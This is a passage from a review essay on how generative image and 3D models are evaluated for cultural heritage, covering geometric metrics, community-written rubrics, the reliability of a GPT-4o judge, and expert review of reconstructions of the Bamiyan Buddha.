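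The instructions to the models may partly explain the loss of detail. The models had to write a short text that put cultural significance ahead of visual form, and to avoid describing everything visible. That is reasonable for a museum label but not for a description used to redraw the object. A model told to record every handle, crack and inscription might have kept more of the object's particular details.

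### East Asia and the Americas

The differences between regions are much larger than those between describers. This table combines the results for the five models:

| Region | Objects | Photographs recognised | Drawings recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 75 | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Ancient Mediterranean | 100 | 56.0% | 61.2% |
| Europe | 99 | 54.5% | 52.7% |
| Americas | 100 | 25.0% | 32.8% |

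In the last row, the main difficulty seems to be that many American objects look European. In one case, two descriptions called an object American, but the recogniser still classified one of the resulting drawings as European Rococo. The row doesn't show that models know little about the Maya or the Inca, because the catalogues label 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas "American" and the other one "Mexican".

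The same thing happened in a companion study, *Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether nine models could fill in a museum's catalogue entry from a photograph. One model correctly named the Union Porcelain Works, an American factory, as the maker of a dish, but gave its culture as European. All five fields were right for only 2.13% to 7.87% of objects, depending on the model.

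An American vase in a Dutch style is American because of who made it and where, which its appearance may not reveal. A generated image can reproduce such a vase exactly and still fail a test of whether its culture can be identified. The low score for the Americas is partly due to this difficulty of judging culture by appearance, which also affects real objects.

### Where the errors come from

The recogniser failed to recognise almost half of the real photographs, so a wrong answer about a drawing doesn't show that the drawing is wrong. The describer may have left something out, the generator may have drawn it badly, or the recogniser may have misidentified an accurate drawing. The overall score combines all three kinds of error.

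Comparing the description with both the museum's photograph and the generated image can show whether an error came from the text or the generator. Jiang and colleagues did this for a few objects from an earlier pilot. The description of a wall light wrongly gave it a classical mask and symmetrical arms, when the real one has animal heads and asymmetrical branches. A generated portrait on a jar faced the wrong way because the description didn't specify its direction. The generator added lids to a set of vases that have none in the museum's photograph.

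Sometimes a mistake in the text changes what the object means. One model described four Chinese wall panels as landscapes "executed in ink on stone" in the tradition of scholar painters. According to the case notes, the makers did not paint the panels but chose slabs of stone whose natural patterns resembled landscapes, then cut and mounted them. A drawing based on the model's text could pass as Chinese art under a recogniser that only names cultures, yet lose the idea behind the panels, which is that people found these landscapes in nature.

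### Measuring the shape of a 3D model

Comparing geometry is a stricter test. Laser and structured-light scanners measure a surface to within a millimetre or less, as *Hands-Free Heritage* (2025) explains. Photogrammetry, a cheaper method, calculates the shape from many overlapping photographs. Even these models are approximations. *Light and 3D* (2025), on digitising objects from France's national archaeology museum, points out that a heritage object, unlike a product designed on a computer, has no perfect digital reference.

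To compare a generated model with a measured one, a program aligns the two and samples points from both surfaces. Let $P$ be the points on the generated model and $Q$ those on the measured one. The Chamfer distance finds the nearest point on the other model for every point, squares the distance between them and averages the results in both directions:

$$\mathrm{CD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q}\lVert p-q\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P}\lVert q-p\rVert^2$$

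The F-score uses a tolerance, $\tau$. Precision is the share of generated points that lie within $\tau$ of the measured model, and recall is the share of measured points that lie within $\tau$ of the generated one. The F-score combines them:

$$F=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a generated vase is perfect except that it lacks a handle, which accounts for 10% of the real vase's surface. Precision is 1 because every generated point matches the real vase, but recall is 0.9 because the points on the real handle have no match. The F-score is therefore about 0.95, which looks excellent even though a curator would immediately notice the missing handle.

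### Single artefacts and buildings

In *Enhancing Cultural Heritage with Generative AI*, Balloni, Paolanti and colleagues (2025) used these measures to test TRELLIS, which generates 3D models from images. They chose a Greek vase, the bust of Nefertiti in Berlin, a minaret of the Umayyad Mosque in Damascus, and a castle and a hermitage in Spain. They rendered 125 images from an existing 3D model of each. They gave TRELLIS either one or 100 of these images and used the other 25 to check how the result looked from the same viewpoints.

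For the visual check, the table shows SSIM, which compares patterns of light and dark in two images and is 1 if they are identical. Each cell gives the result from one image, then from 100:

| Subject | Chamfer distance (lower is better) | F-score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek vase | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.996 / 0.993 | 0.915 / 0.929 |
| Nefertiti | 0.011 / 0.001 | 0.805 / 1.000 | 0.882 / 0.904 |
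| Minaret | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.997 / 0.998 | 0.974 / 0.995 |
| Castle | 0.020 / 0.016 | 0.744 / 0.773 | 0.795 / 0.793 |
| Hermitage | 0.018 / 0.006 | 0.792 / 0.965 | 0.747 / 0.767 |

Balloni and colleagues conclude that such generators are ready to document single artefacts but struggle with architecture. However, the minaret, a building, has some of the best scores in the table. They group it with the vase and the bust because its shape is fairly simple and mostly symmetrical. The results therefore suggest more of a difference between simple and complex shapes than between artefacts and buildings, but five subjects are too few to be sure.

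Training probably matters as well, since TRELLIS learned from about 500,000 3D models, mostly of single objects. *SynCity 3000* (2026) found similar problems when it applied generators of this kind to whole scenes. TRELLIS blurred the details, and two other generators sometimes left holes in the geometry.

The high scores for the vase and Nefertiti also need some caution. Balloni and colleagues don't give the tolerance behind their F-scores, so a perfect 1.000 means only that every point fell within an unknown distance. They report average Chamfer distances in metres, but the formula squares each distance, and an error of about a centimetre would be implausibly small for a castle. The figures probably refer to scaled-down digital models. If so, they don't show how far out of place a real wall would be.

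Four of the five reference models also came from Sketchfab, a website for sharing 3D models. The paper describes photogrammetry only for the minaret, so the other comparisons show how well TRELLIS copied a digital model, not necessarily how well it matched the real object. One of TRELLIS's training collections, Objaverse-XL, includes models from Sketchfab, so TRELLIS may have been trained on the same Nefertiti model. Balloni and colleagues don't report checking for this.

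### Newer generators and real museum objects

In *Evaluating Generative AI for Museum Artifacts Documentation*, Farella, Rigon and colleagues (2026) tested three newer generators, SAM3D, Tripo3D and Trellis2, on seven museum objects and a drinking glass. They gave each generator a single image of each object and compared the results with photogrammetric models. All three versions of a prehistoric saw made of wood and flint differed so much from the original that the researchers couldn't align them well enough to measure the error.

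The results for a decorated ceramic vessel, about 31 cm across its longest side, show why shape alone isn't enough. Distances are apparently in millimetres. LPIPS is a measure of visual difference that is meant to match human perception, and lower is better:

| | SAM3D | Tripo3D | Trellis2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of surface errors | 14.8 | 15.2 | 7.4 |
| Largest surface error | 49.0 | 67.7 | 36.3 |
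| SSIM | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.715 |
| LPIPS | 0.434 | 0.300 | 0.329 |
| Correct decoration | No | Yes | No |

Trellis2 reproduced the vessel's shape most accurately but gave it the wrong decoration, while Tripo3D got the decoration right but had the least accurate shape. The two vessels with the wrong decoration scored marginally higher on SSIM, while Tripo3D's scored better on LPIPS. Choosing a model by its geometry would therefore mean accepting the wrong decoration, which could be a worse mistake than a less accurate shape for a museum that wants to show what the vessel meant to its makers.

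Farella and colleagues rank Tripo3D first overall, partly because it had the smallest median error, 0.503 compared with 0.633 for Trellis2. But these errors are signed, with points outside the real surface counted as positive and points inside it as negative. If we ignore the signs, Trellis2 has a smaller median error than Tripo3D, 1.064 compared with 1.361.

Farella and colleagues' broader conclusion is better supported. They judge the generators useful for quick, approximate visualisation but not yet accurate enough for documenting heritage. This contradicts Balloni and colleagues' view that the technology is already good enough for single artefacts. Farella and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they report the size of each object and used measured models for all the museum pieces. An error of 36 mm on a 31 cm vessel may not matter in a video game, but a conservator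 couldn't use that model to make a replacement part.

A single image also doesn't show the back of the object. *CUPID* (2025), which presents another image-to-3D generator, describes its goal as matching the visible parts while allowing variety in the hidden ones. A photographer can walk around a surviving vase, but if only one old photograph of a lost vase exists, nothing can show which of several plausible backs is right.

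Some subjects never had a 3D original. *A Semi-Automated Framework for 3D Reconstruction of Medieval Manuscript Miniatures* (2026) turned 69 painted figures into 3D models and could compare only the front view with the painting. Its other measures checked whether the figures had depth and a closed surface suitable for 3D printing. A figure could score well on all of these measures even if its back looked unlike anything a medieval painter would have imagined.

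### Generated worlds

Some generators now make whole scenes that people can explore, which means inventing much more than the back of a vase. Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026), from a research project at Stanford and the University of Southern California, describes how its writer gave Google DeepMind's Genie 3 a Dorothea Lange photograph of migrant workers in the 1930s and was walking around inside it within seconds. When the writer turned around, there was a landscape with convincing period detail that isn't in Lange's photograph. The scene began to degrade after about 30 seconds, but nothing in it marked where the photograph ended and the invention began.

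This was one person's trial rather than a measured test, but it shows that such a world can fall far short of the London Charter, which demands that makers separate evidence from hypothesis. The Genie 3 world came with no record of which parts were invented, so someone could post a recording of the walk as footage of a real place.

Researchers have started to measure the accuracy of generated scenes, though not specifically for heritage. *Building Rome from a Single Image* (2026), which covers scenes in general despite its title, compares generated scenes with real scans using the Chamfer distance and F-score. Where no scan exists, it checks only whether the scene is consistent with the photograph, which can't show whether the part behind the camera is right.

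*Search-to-World* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names heritage visualisation as one possible use for its system, which searches the web for an existing 3D world that fits a user's request or builds one from online video. Building from video at least ties the result to footage of a real place. But the models that judge the 300 test requests assess only visual quality and whether the world matches the request. They don't compare the world with a survey, so a castle with a tower in the wrong place could pass.

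Researchers could run a stricter test on any heritage site that has already been scanned by surveyors. They could give a generator one photograph of the site and compare the resulting world with the scan, measuring the parts visible in the photograph separately from the parts the generator invented. For a lost site, they could hold back a second historical photograph, taken from the opposite direction, and check how much of it the generated world matches.

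## Rubrics written with the communities depicted

A scan can show whether a generated castle has its tower in the right place, but nothing comparable exists for a dance, a game or a boat race. The best evidence is often what people who know the practice say about it. For most of the cultural benchmarks, such people rated finished images by answering questions that researchers had written. Researchers can instead start by asking them what a correct image must contain, then turn the answers into a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring any number of new images.

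### Defining a concept before measuring it

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare evaluating generative AI with measuring democracy or media bias. Concepts like these are abstract, people disagree about what they mean, and nobody can observe them directly. Social scientists deal with this by separating four levels, which the paper adapts from work by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier:

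1. The background concept is everything that people understand by a term such as "culturally appropriate".
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that says which observable features count and how they combine.
3. The measurement instrument is whatever applies the definition, such as instructions for human raters or for a model judge.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

Machine-learning researchers often try to measure a broad idea without first defining it. For example, they might ask raters to score "cultural fidelity" from 1 to 5, leaving each rater to supply a definition.

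Writing the definition separately from the measurement tool lets communities help write it. A drummer can explain what makes a drum recognisable without knowing how a model judge works. If the drummer sees only the finished tool, the designers' assumptions are much harder to find and dispute. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, add a practical reason. Involving people at every stage doesn't scale well, but a definition they helped write can be applied to thousands of images.

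Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for checking an instrument, and consider the common method of comparing its scores with labelled examples too narrow. For content validity, researchers check whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept and whether people dispute it. For discriminant validity, they check whether the scores measure something other than a neighbouring concept, which matters here because a score for cultural fidelity could be measuring image quality. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores.

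In practice, definitions and instruments are hard to separate. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people used a program that suggested criteria for grading a language model's output. They removed some suggestions and added one or two of their own. The study found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also changes their criteria. A community may therefore need to see some bad images before it can specify its criteria for a good one.

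### Workshops on six artefacts

Johnson and colleagues used this framework to define "cultural appropriateness". They held workshops with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. They chose these communities because members of the research team belonged to them, and those members helped choose two artefacts for each:

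- For the blind community, the artefacts were a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.
- For Tamil Nadu, they were the mridangam, a barrel-shaped drum used in South Indian classical music, and Pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds.
- For Kerala, they were the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, or snake boat.

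The cane and the notetaker are modern assistive devices, so they test the method and provide no evidence about heritage.

Participants looked at AI-generated images, and those in the UK also looked at real photographs. They said whether each image could be shown to the public and why. Blind participants heard a description of each image and could bring a partner to discuss it with. The groups then listed the features that mattered most. The researchers used these discussions to write 48 yes-or-no criteria, five to ten for each artefact. An image counts as appropriate only if it meets all the criteria for its artefact.

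All three communities were concerned with whether the object could serve its purpose and whether people could tell it from similar objects. For the mridangam, the rubric includes criteria for the leather straps along the drum's body, which a player needs for tuning, and the black discs on its two heads, which affect its tone. To keep the drum recognisable, the rubric also requires that it not resemble a tabla or a dhol, that one end be slightly larger than the other, and that its body have no intricate patterns.

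Under the rubric, the snake boat must be long and narrow, and must not look like a Kerala houseboat, a Chinese dragon boat or a ferry. Its crew must sit in pairs with one paddle each, while one person stands to direct them. These criteria cover how the people are arranged as well as the shape of the boat. Asking whether what the image shows would work in practice is a good way to find errors of arrangement.

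Some of the criteria are hard to apply. The mridangam must be made of jackwood, with heads of goat, cow or buffalo skin, but an assessor can judge only whether a generated drum looks right. Six of the snake boat's ten criteria count as met if nobody is on board, so an empty boat is more likely to pass than one with a crew, even though the crew is a large part of what makes the race worth showing.

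### Rubrics written by a language model

Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a rubric for each artefact. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree was close to the community's, except that it accepted silk where participants insisted on cotton. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen, which a blind user can't read. The mridangam rubric left out the black discs and allowed decorative carvings.

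GPT-4o's snake boat rubric required a typical Kerala setting, such as backwaters or rivers, and decorations such as colourful flags. A developer who used it would reward stereotyped images of the boat, much as CLIPScore can reward domes in a picture of Iran. The guide cane rubric required a red band. Workshop participants explained that red tape often shows that the cane's user is deaf as well as blind, so this criterion would have favoured images that suggest a deafblind user.

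These are serious mistakes, but the comparison is small. The researchers used a 2024 model to generate one rubric per artefact, and the team that wrote the community rubrics judged the results. They didn't score the workshop images with both sets of rubrics to see which came closer to participants' own verdicts.

### How many images passed

The researchers then generated 300 new images, ten of each artefact from each of five models. The team member who had led the work on each artefact's rubric checked its images against every criterion. Only 44 of the 300 passed. The pass rate was 40% for the guide cane, 18% for Pallanguzhi, 12% for the Kasavu saree, 10% for the mridangam, 8% for the braille notetaker and 0% for the snake boat.

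GPT-Image-1 made 29 of the 44 images that passed, and FLUX.1 dev made none. The criteria also show what each model got wrong. Of the five models, only GPT-Image-1 gave the mridangam the correct black discs, but half of its drums still failed, mainly because of patterns on the body.

The comparison between models isn't quite fair because they received different prompts. GPT-Image-1 got a simple one, such as "a photo of a Mridangam". Stable Diffusion 3 had drawn houses and food when given a similar prompt for the snake boat, so for the Indian artefacts the researchers gave the Stable Diffusion and FLUX models longer prompts produced by DALL-E 3's rewriting step. The published long prompt for the snake boat mentions "intricate carvings", although the rubric requires a plain bow. The one for the saree describes it as neatly folded on a table, although the rubric requires visible pleats and drape.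 Some images may have failed because they followed the prompt.

Pass rates for different artefacts are also hard to compare, since a longer list of criteria is harder to satisfy. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, 59% of its images would pass the saree's five criteria but only 35% would pass the snake boat's ten.

### Why the model judge's agreement is misleading

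To test whether software could apply the rubrics, Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same images and criteria. Its verdicts matched the human ones for 78% to 88% of images, depending on the artefact. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because few images deserved to pass and a judge that failed nearly all of them would also have matched the human verdicts often.

Suppose a person passes a share $p$ of the images. The judge agrees with a share $a$ of those passes and a share $r$ of the person's rejections, so its overall agreement is $pa+(1-p)r$. A program that always answers "inappropriate" agrees with the person on a share $1-p$ without examining any image. The judge beats that program only if

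$$pa>(1-p)(1-r)$$

In words, more than half of the images that the judge passes have to be right. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the paper's rounded figures:

| Artefact | Passed by the person | Passed by the judge | Judge's agreement | Agreement if always "inappropriate" | Share of the judge's passes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 76% |
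| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 33% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 36% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 26% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0% |

On five of the six artefacts, always answering "inappropriate" would match the person's answers at least as often as the judge did. The exception is the guide cane, which isn't a heritage object. Over all 300 images, the constant answer would match the person's 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the judge.

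The judge can still help find usable pictures, unlike a program that rejects everything. Of the mridangams it passed, 36% were right, compared with 10% of all the mridangams. A museum could use it to shorten a long list of pictures before asking a person to check them. But if the museum published everything the judge passed, almost two in three of its mridangams would be wrong, and so would all of its snake boats.

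The judge can also reject an image for the wrong reason and still count as agreeing with the person, because failing any one criterion is enough for rejection. It accepted the mridangam's leather straps in 88% of images, while the person accepted them in 32%. When the person found the straps missing or wrong, the judge rejected them only 14% of the time. For 31 of the 48 criteria, always giving the more common answer would match or beat the judge. For example, the judge agreed with the person 98% of the time about whether canes had white sections, but all 50 canes had them, so always answering yes would have scored 100%.

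One of GPT-4o's worst results as a judge may be due to the rubric. It accepted the snake boat's stern in 59% of images, while the researcher accepted it in 2%. Snake boats are usually described as having a tall, curved stern and a long, pointed bow, which the crew face as they paddle. The rubric requires a pointed stern with the crew facing it, so it seems to have swapped the two ends. The researcher presumably knew which end the participants had meant, but GPT-4o had only the rubric's wording to go on.

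People who hadn't attended the workshops had trouble with the wording too. A second researcher scored each set of images and agreed with the first on 64% of the guide canes and 88% to 100% of the other artefacts. But the two agreed only 58% of the time on whether a saree had "heavy embellishments". The researcher who knew the workshop discussions accepted a decorated border, as participants had, while the other allowed no decoration. The written rubric left out part of the definition, which is a problem for any judge that relies on it.

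The researchers' check of the rubrics should be read with similar caution. Rubric scores matched the participants' majority view for more than 80% of the workshop images, but the rubrics were based on the same workshop discussions, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. The mridangam rubric rejected all 16 workshop images and participants accepted two, so labelling every image "inappropriate" would give the same 88% agreement that was reported.

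GPT-4o, the judge, is now an old model, and the researchers did not try to optimise its instructions. A newer model may well do better. Anyone testing one should report how many of the images it passes deserve to pass, because overall agreement will look high whenever most images are bad.

### What happens to disputed features

Participants disagreed about whether 33% of the workshop images were appropriate. The figure ranged from 13% for the snake boat to 63% for Pallanguzhi. The researchers left highly disputed features out of the rubrics and kept those that participants agreed were essential.

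Red tape on guide canes was one of the features they dropped. GPT-4o had required it, and leaving it out is better, but the rubric then can't be used to flag a red-banded cane as wrong for someone who is blind but not deaf. Whether the tape is correct depends on who is holding the cane, so a conditional criterion could have kept that information.

The same could happen with a ritual. If one temple places an offering to the left of a shrine and another to the right, a rubric that omits the position would also accept an offering on the floor behind the priest. Listing both positions and where each is customary would be better. Johnson and colleagues recognise that keeping only what people agree on can reproduce the dominant view within a community, and suggest further discussion or measures that allow more than one right answer.

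### *Back to the Communities*

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) decided against a common rubric in *Back to the Communities*, for which they worked with 59 people from 19 countries. They first reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI and classed only two as community-based evaluations. They compiled a list of cultural elements from this literature, such as clothing, festivals and landmarks, and planned to turn it into a benchmark.

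They then held three online workshops with 34 people, 29 of whom described themselves as experts in a relevant field. Participants added elements to the list, including gait, hairstyles and tribal marks. But some, particularly those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal test. One argued for going back to communities because "They are the ones who know their heritage." Others felt that an image was "off" but couldn't say why, and that feeling is hard to express as a yes-or-no criterion.

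Kiden and colleagues abandoned the benchmark and developed a six-step method:

1. Evaluators write a short statement about who they are and how they belong to the culture.
2. They agree on themes and exact prompts.
3. Before seeing any images, they write down what they expect an image to include or leave out.
4. They generate at least three images per prompt.
5. Each person scores the images and explains the scores, including any stereotypes, demeaning content and emotional reactions.
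6. The group discusses the results.

They tested the method on 312 images from Google's Gemini, with 13 prompts for each of eight countries and three images per prompt. Researchers judged images of their own countries, and 16 outside evaluators also judged images.

Counting stereotypes doesn't show how much people mind them. Evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and considered about half of those demeaning. Ugandan evaluators found 60% of their images demeaning, partly because the pictures showed rural poverty even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. The Swiss group saw stereotypes in every image but found none demeaning, explaining that Switzerland promotes the same idealised picture to tourists.

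The discussions also revealed mistakes that an outsider could miss. One image showed a person in Switzerland wearing Bavarian lederhosen. The only Swiss German in the group objected, while the French-speaking Swiss evaluators found the image coherent. In the Nigerian group, one picture offended the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, but two men saw nothing demeaning in it.

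Kiden and colleagues suggest that such differences follow from gender, age and region, and that similar people agree more. This is plausible, but groups of three or four people are too small to separate these factors. In the South Korean group, the objections to several images came from the youngest evaluator, and Kiden and colleagues attribute them to her age. But in the example they publish, the person who objects is also the researcher, and both outside evaluators are 57.

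The Swiss group's average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 was raised by two perfect scores, for stereotypes and demeaning content, where everyone gave the same answer for every image. Alpha is undefined when answers don't vary, and without those two scores the average is 0.01, or almost no agreement beyond chance.

Gemini gave suspiciously similar images when similar prompts were entered close together. The researchers suspect caching, the reuse of earlier computations, so three images from one prompt may show little of the model's range. The researchers also used only English prompts.

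The recommendations don't depend on these numbers. Kiden and colleagues want researchers to report who the raters were, combine scores with discussion, and document how they made and judged the images. They ask developers to involve communities early, give users a way to report bad images, and have the software ask for details or offer several versions when a request is unclear. One workshop participant went further, saying that generators should refuse to depict communities if they lack information about them or permission to show them. Refusal may be the only appropriate response to a request for an image of a ritual that its practitioners keep private.

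### Who may speak for a community

Neither study's participants can represent a whole culture. Johnson and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own networks, and describe them as experts in their own experience, not as representatives. The Indian workshops had four or five people per artefact. They had to speak English and have lived in the state for several years, but they didn't need experience playing a mridangam or paddling a snake boat. A resident can probably tell a snake boat from a houseboat, but a member of a racing crew would know better how to hold the paddle.

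UK participants received £75, while Indian participants received 500 rupees, then less than £5, for sessions of up to two hours. Living costs explain some of the difference but may not explain all of it. The researchers describe their approach as consultation and acknowledge that it can become exploitative if people are poorly paid or others misuse the results. Participants contributed knowledge and preferences, but the research team chose the artefacts, wrote the criteria and decided which disputes to leave out.

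In six workshops, Nguyen and colleagues asked 23 participants to criticise an existing definition of "erasure", a harm in which a system ignores a group or denies its existence or its needs. The participants largely agreed with the definition but found gaps and unclear boundaries. Revising a definition takes less work than starting from nothing, and a museum could do the same with a draft rubric. But people may correct the items in front of them and not notice what is missing. The researchers also acknowledge that participants didn't have full authority over the definition.

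Communities may also want something other than accuracy. Braille notetakers can have either a standard or a braille keyboard, but blind participants preferred images showing a braille keyboard, partly because such images support their campaign for investment in accessible technology. That is a good reason to choose one accurate image over another, but not to show a historical scene that the sources contradict. A rubric for a reconstruction should therefore label each criterion as based on evidence or preference.

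For a lost practice, it may be unclear whom to ask. People who recreate the Orchid Pavilion gathering today know their own version of the game, which may differ from the one played in 353. They can judge whether the cups could reach the guests and whether the turns make sense, but specialists are needed to date a cup's shape.

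## Expert review of reconstructed monuments and interiors

People who live near the site of a lost statue may remember what it meant to them but not its dimensions, such as the width of its shoulders. Determining those requires specialists who can read survey drawings and know the sculpture of the period. Arzomand and colleagues included such specialists in the image-generation process of their Heritage-Aligned Reconstruction Framework (HARF), which they tested on the Western Buddha of Bamiyan.

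The statue was about 55 metres tall and stood in a niche in a sandstone cliff in central Afghanistan. Radiocarbon dates suggest that sculptors made it around 618, carving the body from the rock and finishing it in plaster made of mud and straw. It had lost its forearms and facial features long before the Taliban blew it up in March 2001.

### From the archive to the prompt

The researchers first collected photographs of the statue taken by French and German archaeologists between the 1920s and the 1960s, measured drawings made by Japanese teams in the 1970s, and scans made after 2001 of what remained of the site. Where these sources disagreed, the researchers kept the best-attested or most precise value and recorded the uncertainty. Puzzlingly, the paper says that measurements such as the height of the niche and the width of the shoulders came from "questionnaire data" before the researchers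 checked them against other sources. This may be a slip, but a questionnaire is a poor starting point for measurements meant to limit guesswork.

The sources then went into a prompt template, the Dynamic Prompt Blueprint. One layer gives dimensions and proportions, and another covers style, materials and weathering. A technical layer sets the lighting and composition and lists what the generator should leave out, such as modern materials. Specialists' comments made the wording more exact. "Rocky cliff" became "stratified sandstone with monastic cells", and "flowing robe" became a description of stepped pleats in the style of Gandhara, an ancient region to the south-east known for its Buddhist sculpture.

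HARF's rules exclude undocumented features, including haloes. Yet *Generalising HARF Beyond Bamiyan* (Arzomand and Kalganova, 2026), a follow-up about a temple in Syria, lists a halo and a lotus among the symbols in the Bamiyan prompt. The Bamiyan template also includes the abhaya mudra, a raised open hand that signifies protection, although the forearms are missing and nobody can identify the original gesture without them. A raised hand is a reasonable guess from similar statues, but under the London Charter the makers should label it as a guess.

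It is also unclear which period the images should show. When new, the statue had hands, a face and fresh plaster, but by the time it was photographed it was worn and faceless. HARF's prompts specify centuries of weathering, and its software compares the results with photographs from before 2001, but its experts rate the face, the hair and the gesture. They would have little to rate in an image that matched the photographs perfectly. Nine of the 33 specialists on the first review panel wanted the prompt to be clearer about the period, and one suggested specifying either the original construction or the state before the destruction.

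### Scoring the prompt

Before generating images, the researchers score the prompt with a Prompt Sufficiency Index (PSI), which should show whether it contains enough detail. They define the index in two incompatible ways. Their methods section gives a prompt up to ten points each for structural, cultural and technical content, and requires 24 of the 30 points before generation. Their results section uses a different formula. Experts rate how important each of $n$ kinds of detail is ($W_i$) and how well the prompt covers it ($R_i$), both from 1 to 5:

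$$\mathrm{PSI}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_iR_i$$

For Bamiyan, the scores for seven kinds of detail, ranging from architectural dimensions to lighting, averaged $97/7\approx 13.86$ out of a possible 25. Arzomand and colleagues convert this to 3.6 out of 5 without showing how. Scaling the average in proportion gives 2.77, and mapping the range of 1 to 25 onto 1 to 5 gives 3.14.

There are at least two ways to arrive at 3.6. A weighted average is usually calculated by dividing by the total weight, so if the seven importance ratings added up to 27, dividing 97 by 27 instead of 7 would give 3.59. Or 3.6 may be the panel's average answer to a general question about the prompt. Arzomand and Kalganova report that 32 of the 33 members averaged 3.69 on that question, and a low answer from the remaining member would bring the average down to 3.6.

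The published formula gives a higher index when experts rate the details as more important, even if the prompt stays the same. For example, if all seven kinds of detail score 3 for coverage, the index is 9 when the experts rate the importance of each as 3, and 15 when they rate it as 5. A true weighted average would be 3 in both cases.

It is also unclear whether the Bamiyan prompt met HARF's standard, because the panel rated it on a different scale. HARF's threshold is 24 out of 30, or 80% of the maximum, while the panel's rating of 3.6 out of 5 is 72%. If the two scales were comparable, the prompt would have failed.

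Even with a consistent formula, the index would measure the prompt rather than the image. A precise but wrong measurement in the prompt could get full marks if the raters missed the mistake, and the image might not reflect a correct one. The lowest ratings, for surroundings, materials and symbolism, did help the researchers find gaps. They also report that scores rose where they had added detail, but that is almost inevitable for an index of how much detail a prompt contains. They could test the index properly by generating images from low-scoring and high-scoring prompts and having experts rate the images without knowing which prompt produced each one.

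### Generating and screening the images

The researchers compared seven generators on 50 heritage prompts. Five evaluators gave OpenAI's Sora the highest scores, 9.2 out of 10 for historical detail and 9.3 for architectural precision. Stable Diffusion XL got 6.5 and 6.7. The researchers then used Sora for the main images and two Google systems for quick trial versions. Fifteen variants of the prompt yielded more than 200 images. The researchers also merged the best parts of images from different systems into single images.

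Software screened the results before experts saw them, converting pixels into metres and checking proportions such as the height of the head relative to the whole figure. HARF accepts deviations of about 1% to 3%. If 20 pixels represent one metre, the 55-metre statue should be 1,100 pixels tall, and a 3% tolerance allows an error of 33 pixels, or 1.65 metres.

The software also compares each image with the historical photographs:

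- Feature matching looks for small, distinctive spots that appear in both pictures, such as the corner of a cave opening. A method called ORB gives each spot a short code and pairs up spots with similar codes. Some pairs will be wrong, so another method, RANSAC, picks a few at random, works out how one picture would have to shift, turn or tilt to line up with the other, and counts how many of the remaining pairs fit. After many attempts, it keeps the alignment that the most pairs support.
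- SSIM, the measure that researchers also used to compare 3D models, looks at patterns of light and dark.
- HOG, short for histogram of oriented gradients, divides a picture into small cells and counts the directions of the edges in each one. A robe with vertical folds produces different counts from one with curved folds.

These methods are good at catching a squat figure or a niche of the wrong shape, but Arzomand and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are less sensitive to fine anatomy and style. For example, a robe could have edges running in roughly the right directions and still have folds that no Gandharan sculptor would have made.

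The scores also depend heavily on the camera's position. An accurate image seen from across the valley would score low against a photograph taken from the foot of the cliff. Arzomand and Kalganova skipped the screen in their Syrian follow-up because they had no photographs that matched the viewpoints of the generated images, so the scores would mostly have measured composition and framing.

At Bamiyan, experts rejected several images that had done well in the automatic screening. This is good evidence that the screening can't replace expert review, although the paper doesn't report how many images were rejected. It is harder to detect when the screening wrongly rejects a good image, because an expert may never see it. Arzomand and colleagues log conflicts between the software and the experts, but they still see a high risk that the software will misrank culturally correct images.

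### Two panels and a rubric

The researchers approached 50 specialists for the first panel, and 33 took part. They answered a 53-item questionnaire about the prompts and 23 images, covering the structure of the statue and niche, the figure's style and symbolism, and the surroundings. By the researchers' count, 40% had a historical specialism, 35% a technical one and 25% a mixture. The follow-up gave a more informative breakdown by profession, in which only four people listed archaeology as their main background. Others worked in fields such as construction, architecture and machine learning. They could give useful opinions on proportions or prompts, but the panel's majority view on Gandharan drapery can't be taken as the majority view of people who study it.

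Panel members saw labelled successive versions side by side. If the labels revealed the order, members who expected improvement may have favoured the later versions.

The researchers then invited twelve members of this panel to a second round, and five completed it. All five had worked on the conservation or documentation of Bamiyan, and they included former surveyors, UNESCO assessors and specialists in Buddhist imagery. They scored 18 final images with a 75-point rubric. Because the researchers had refined these images using the first panel's comments, the five were partly judging how well the images reflected their own panel's advice. New reviewers would have been more independent.

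The rubric's largest category, historical authenticity, covers the face, gesture, drapery and materials. Structural plausibility concerns proportions and whether the structure could have stood. Cultural sensitivity includes respect for the site's religious significance, and technical quality covers lighting, atmosphere and resolution. Here are two invented images with the same total:

| Category | Maximum | Image A | Image B |
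|---|---|---|---|
| Historical authenticity | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| Structural plausibility | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Technical quality | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 75 | 59 | 59 |

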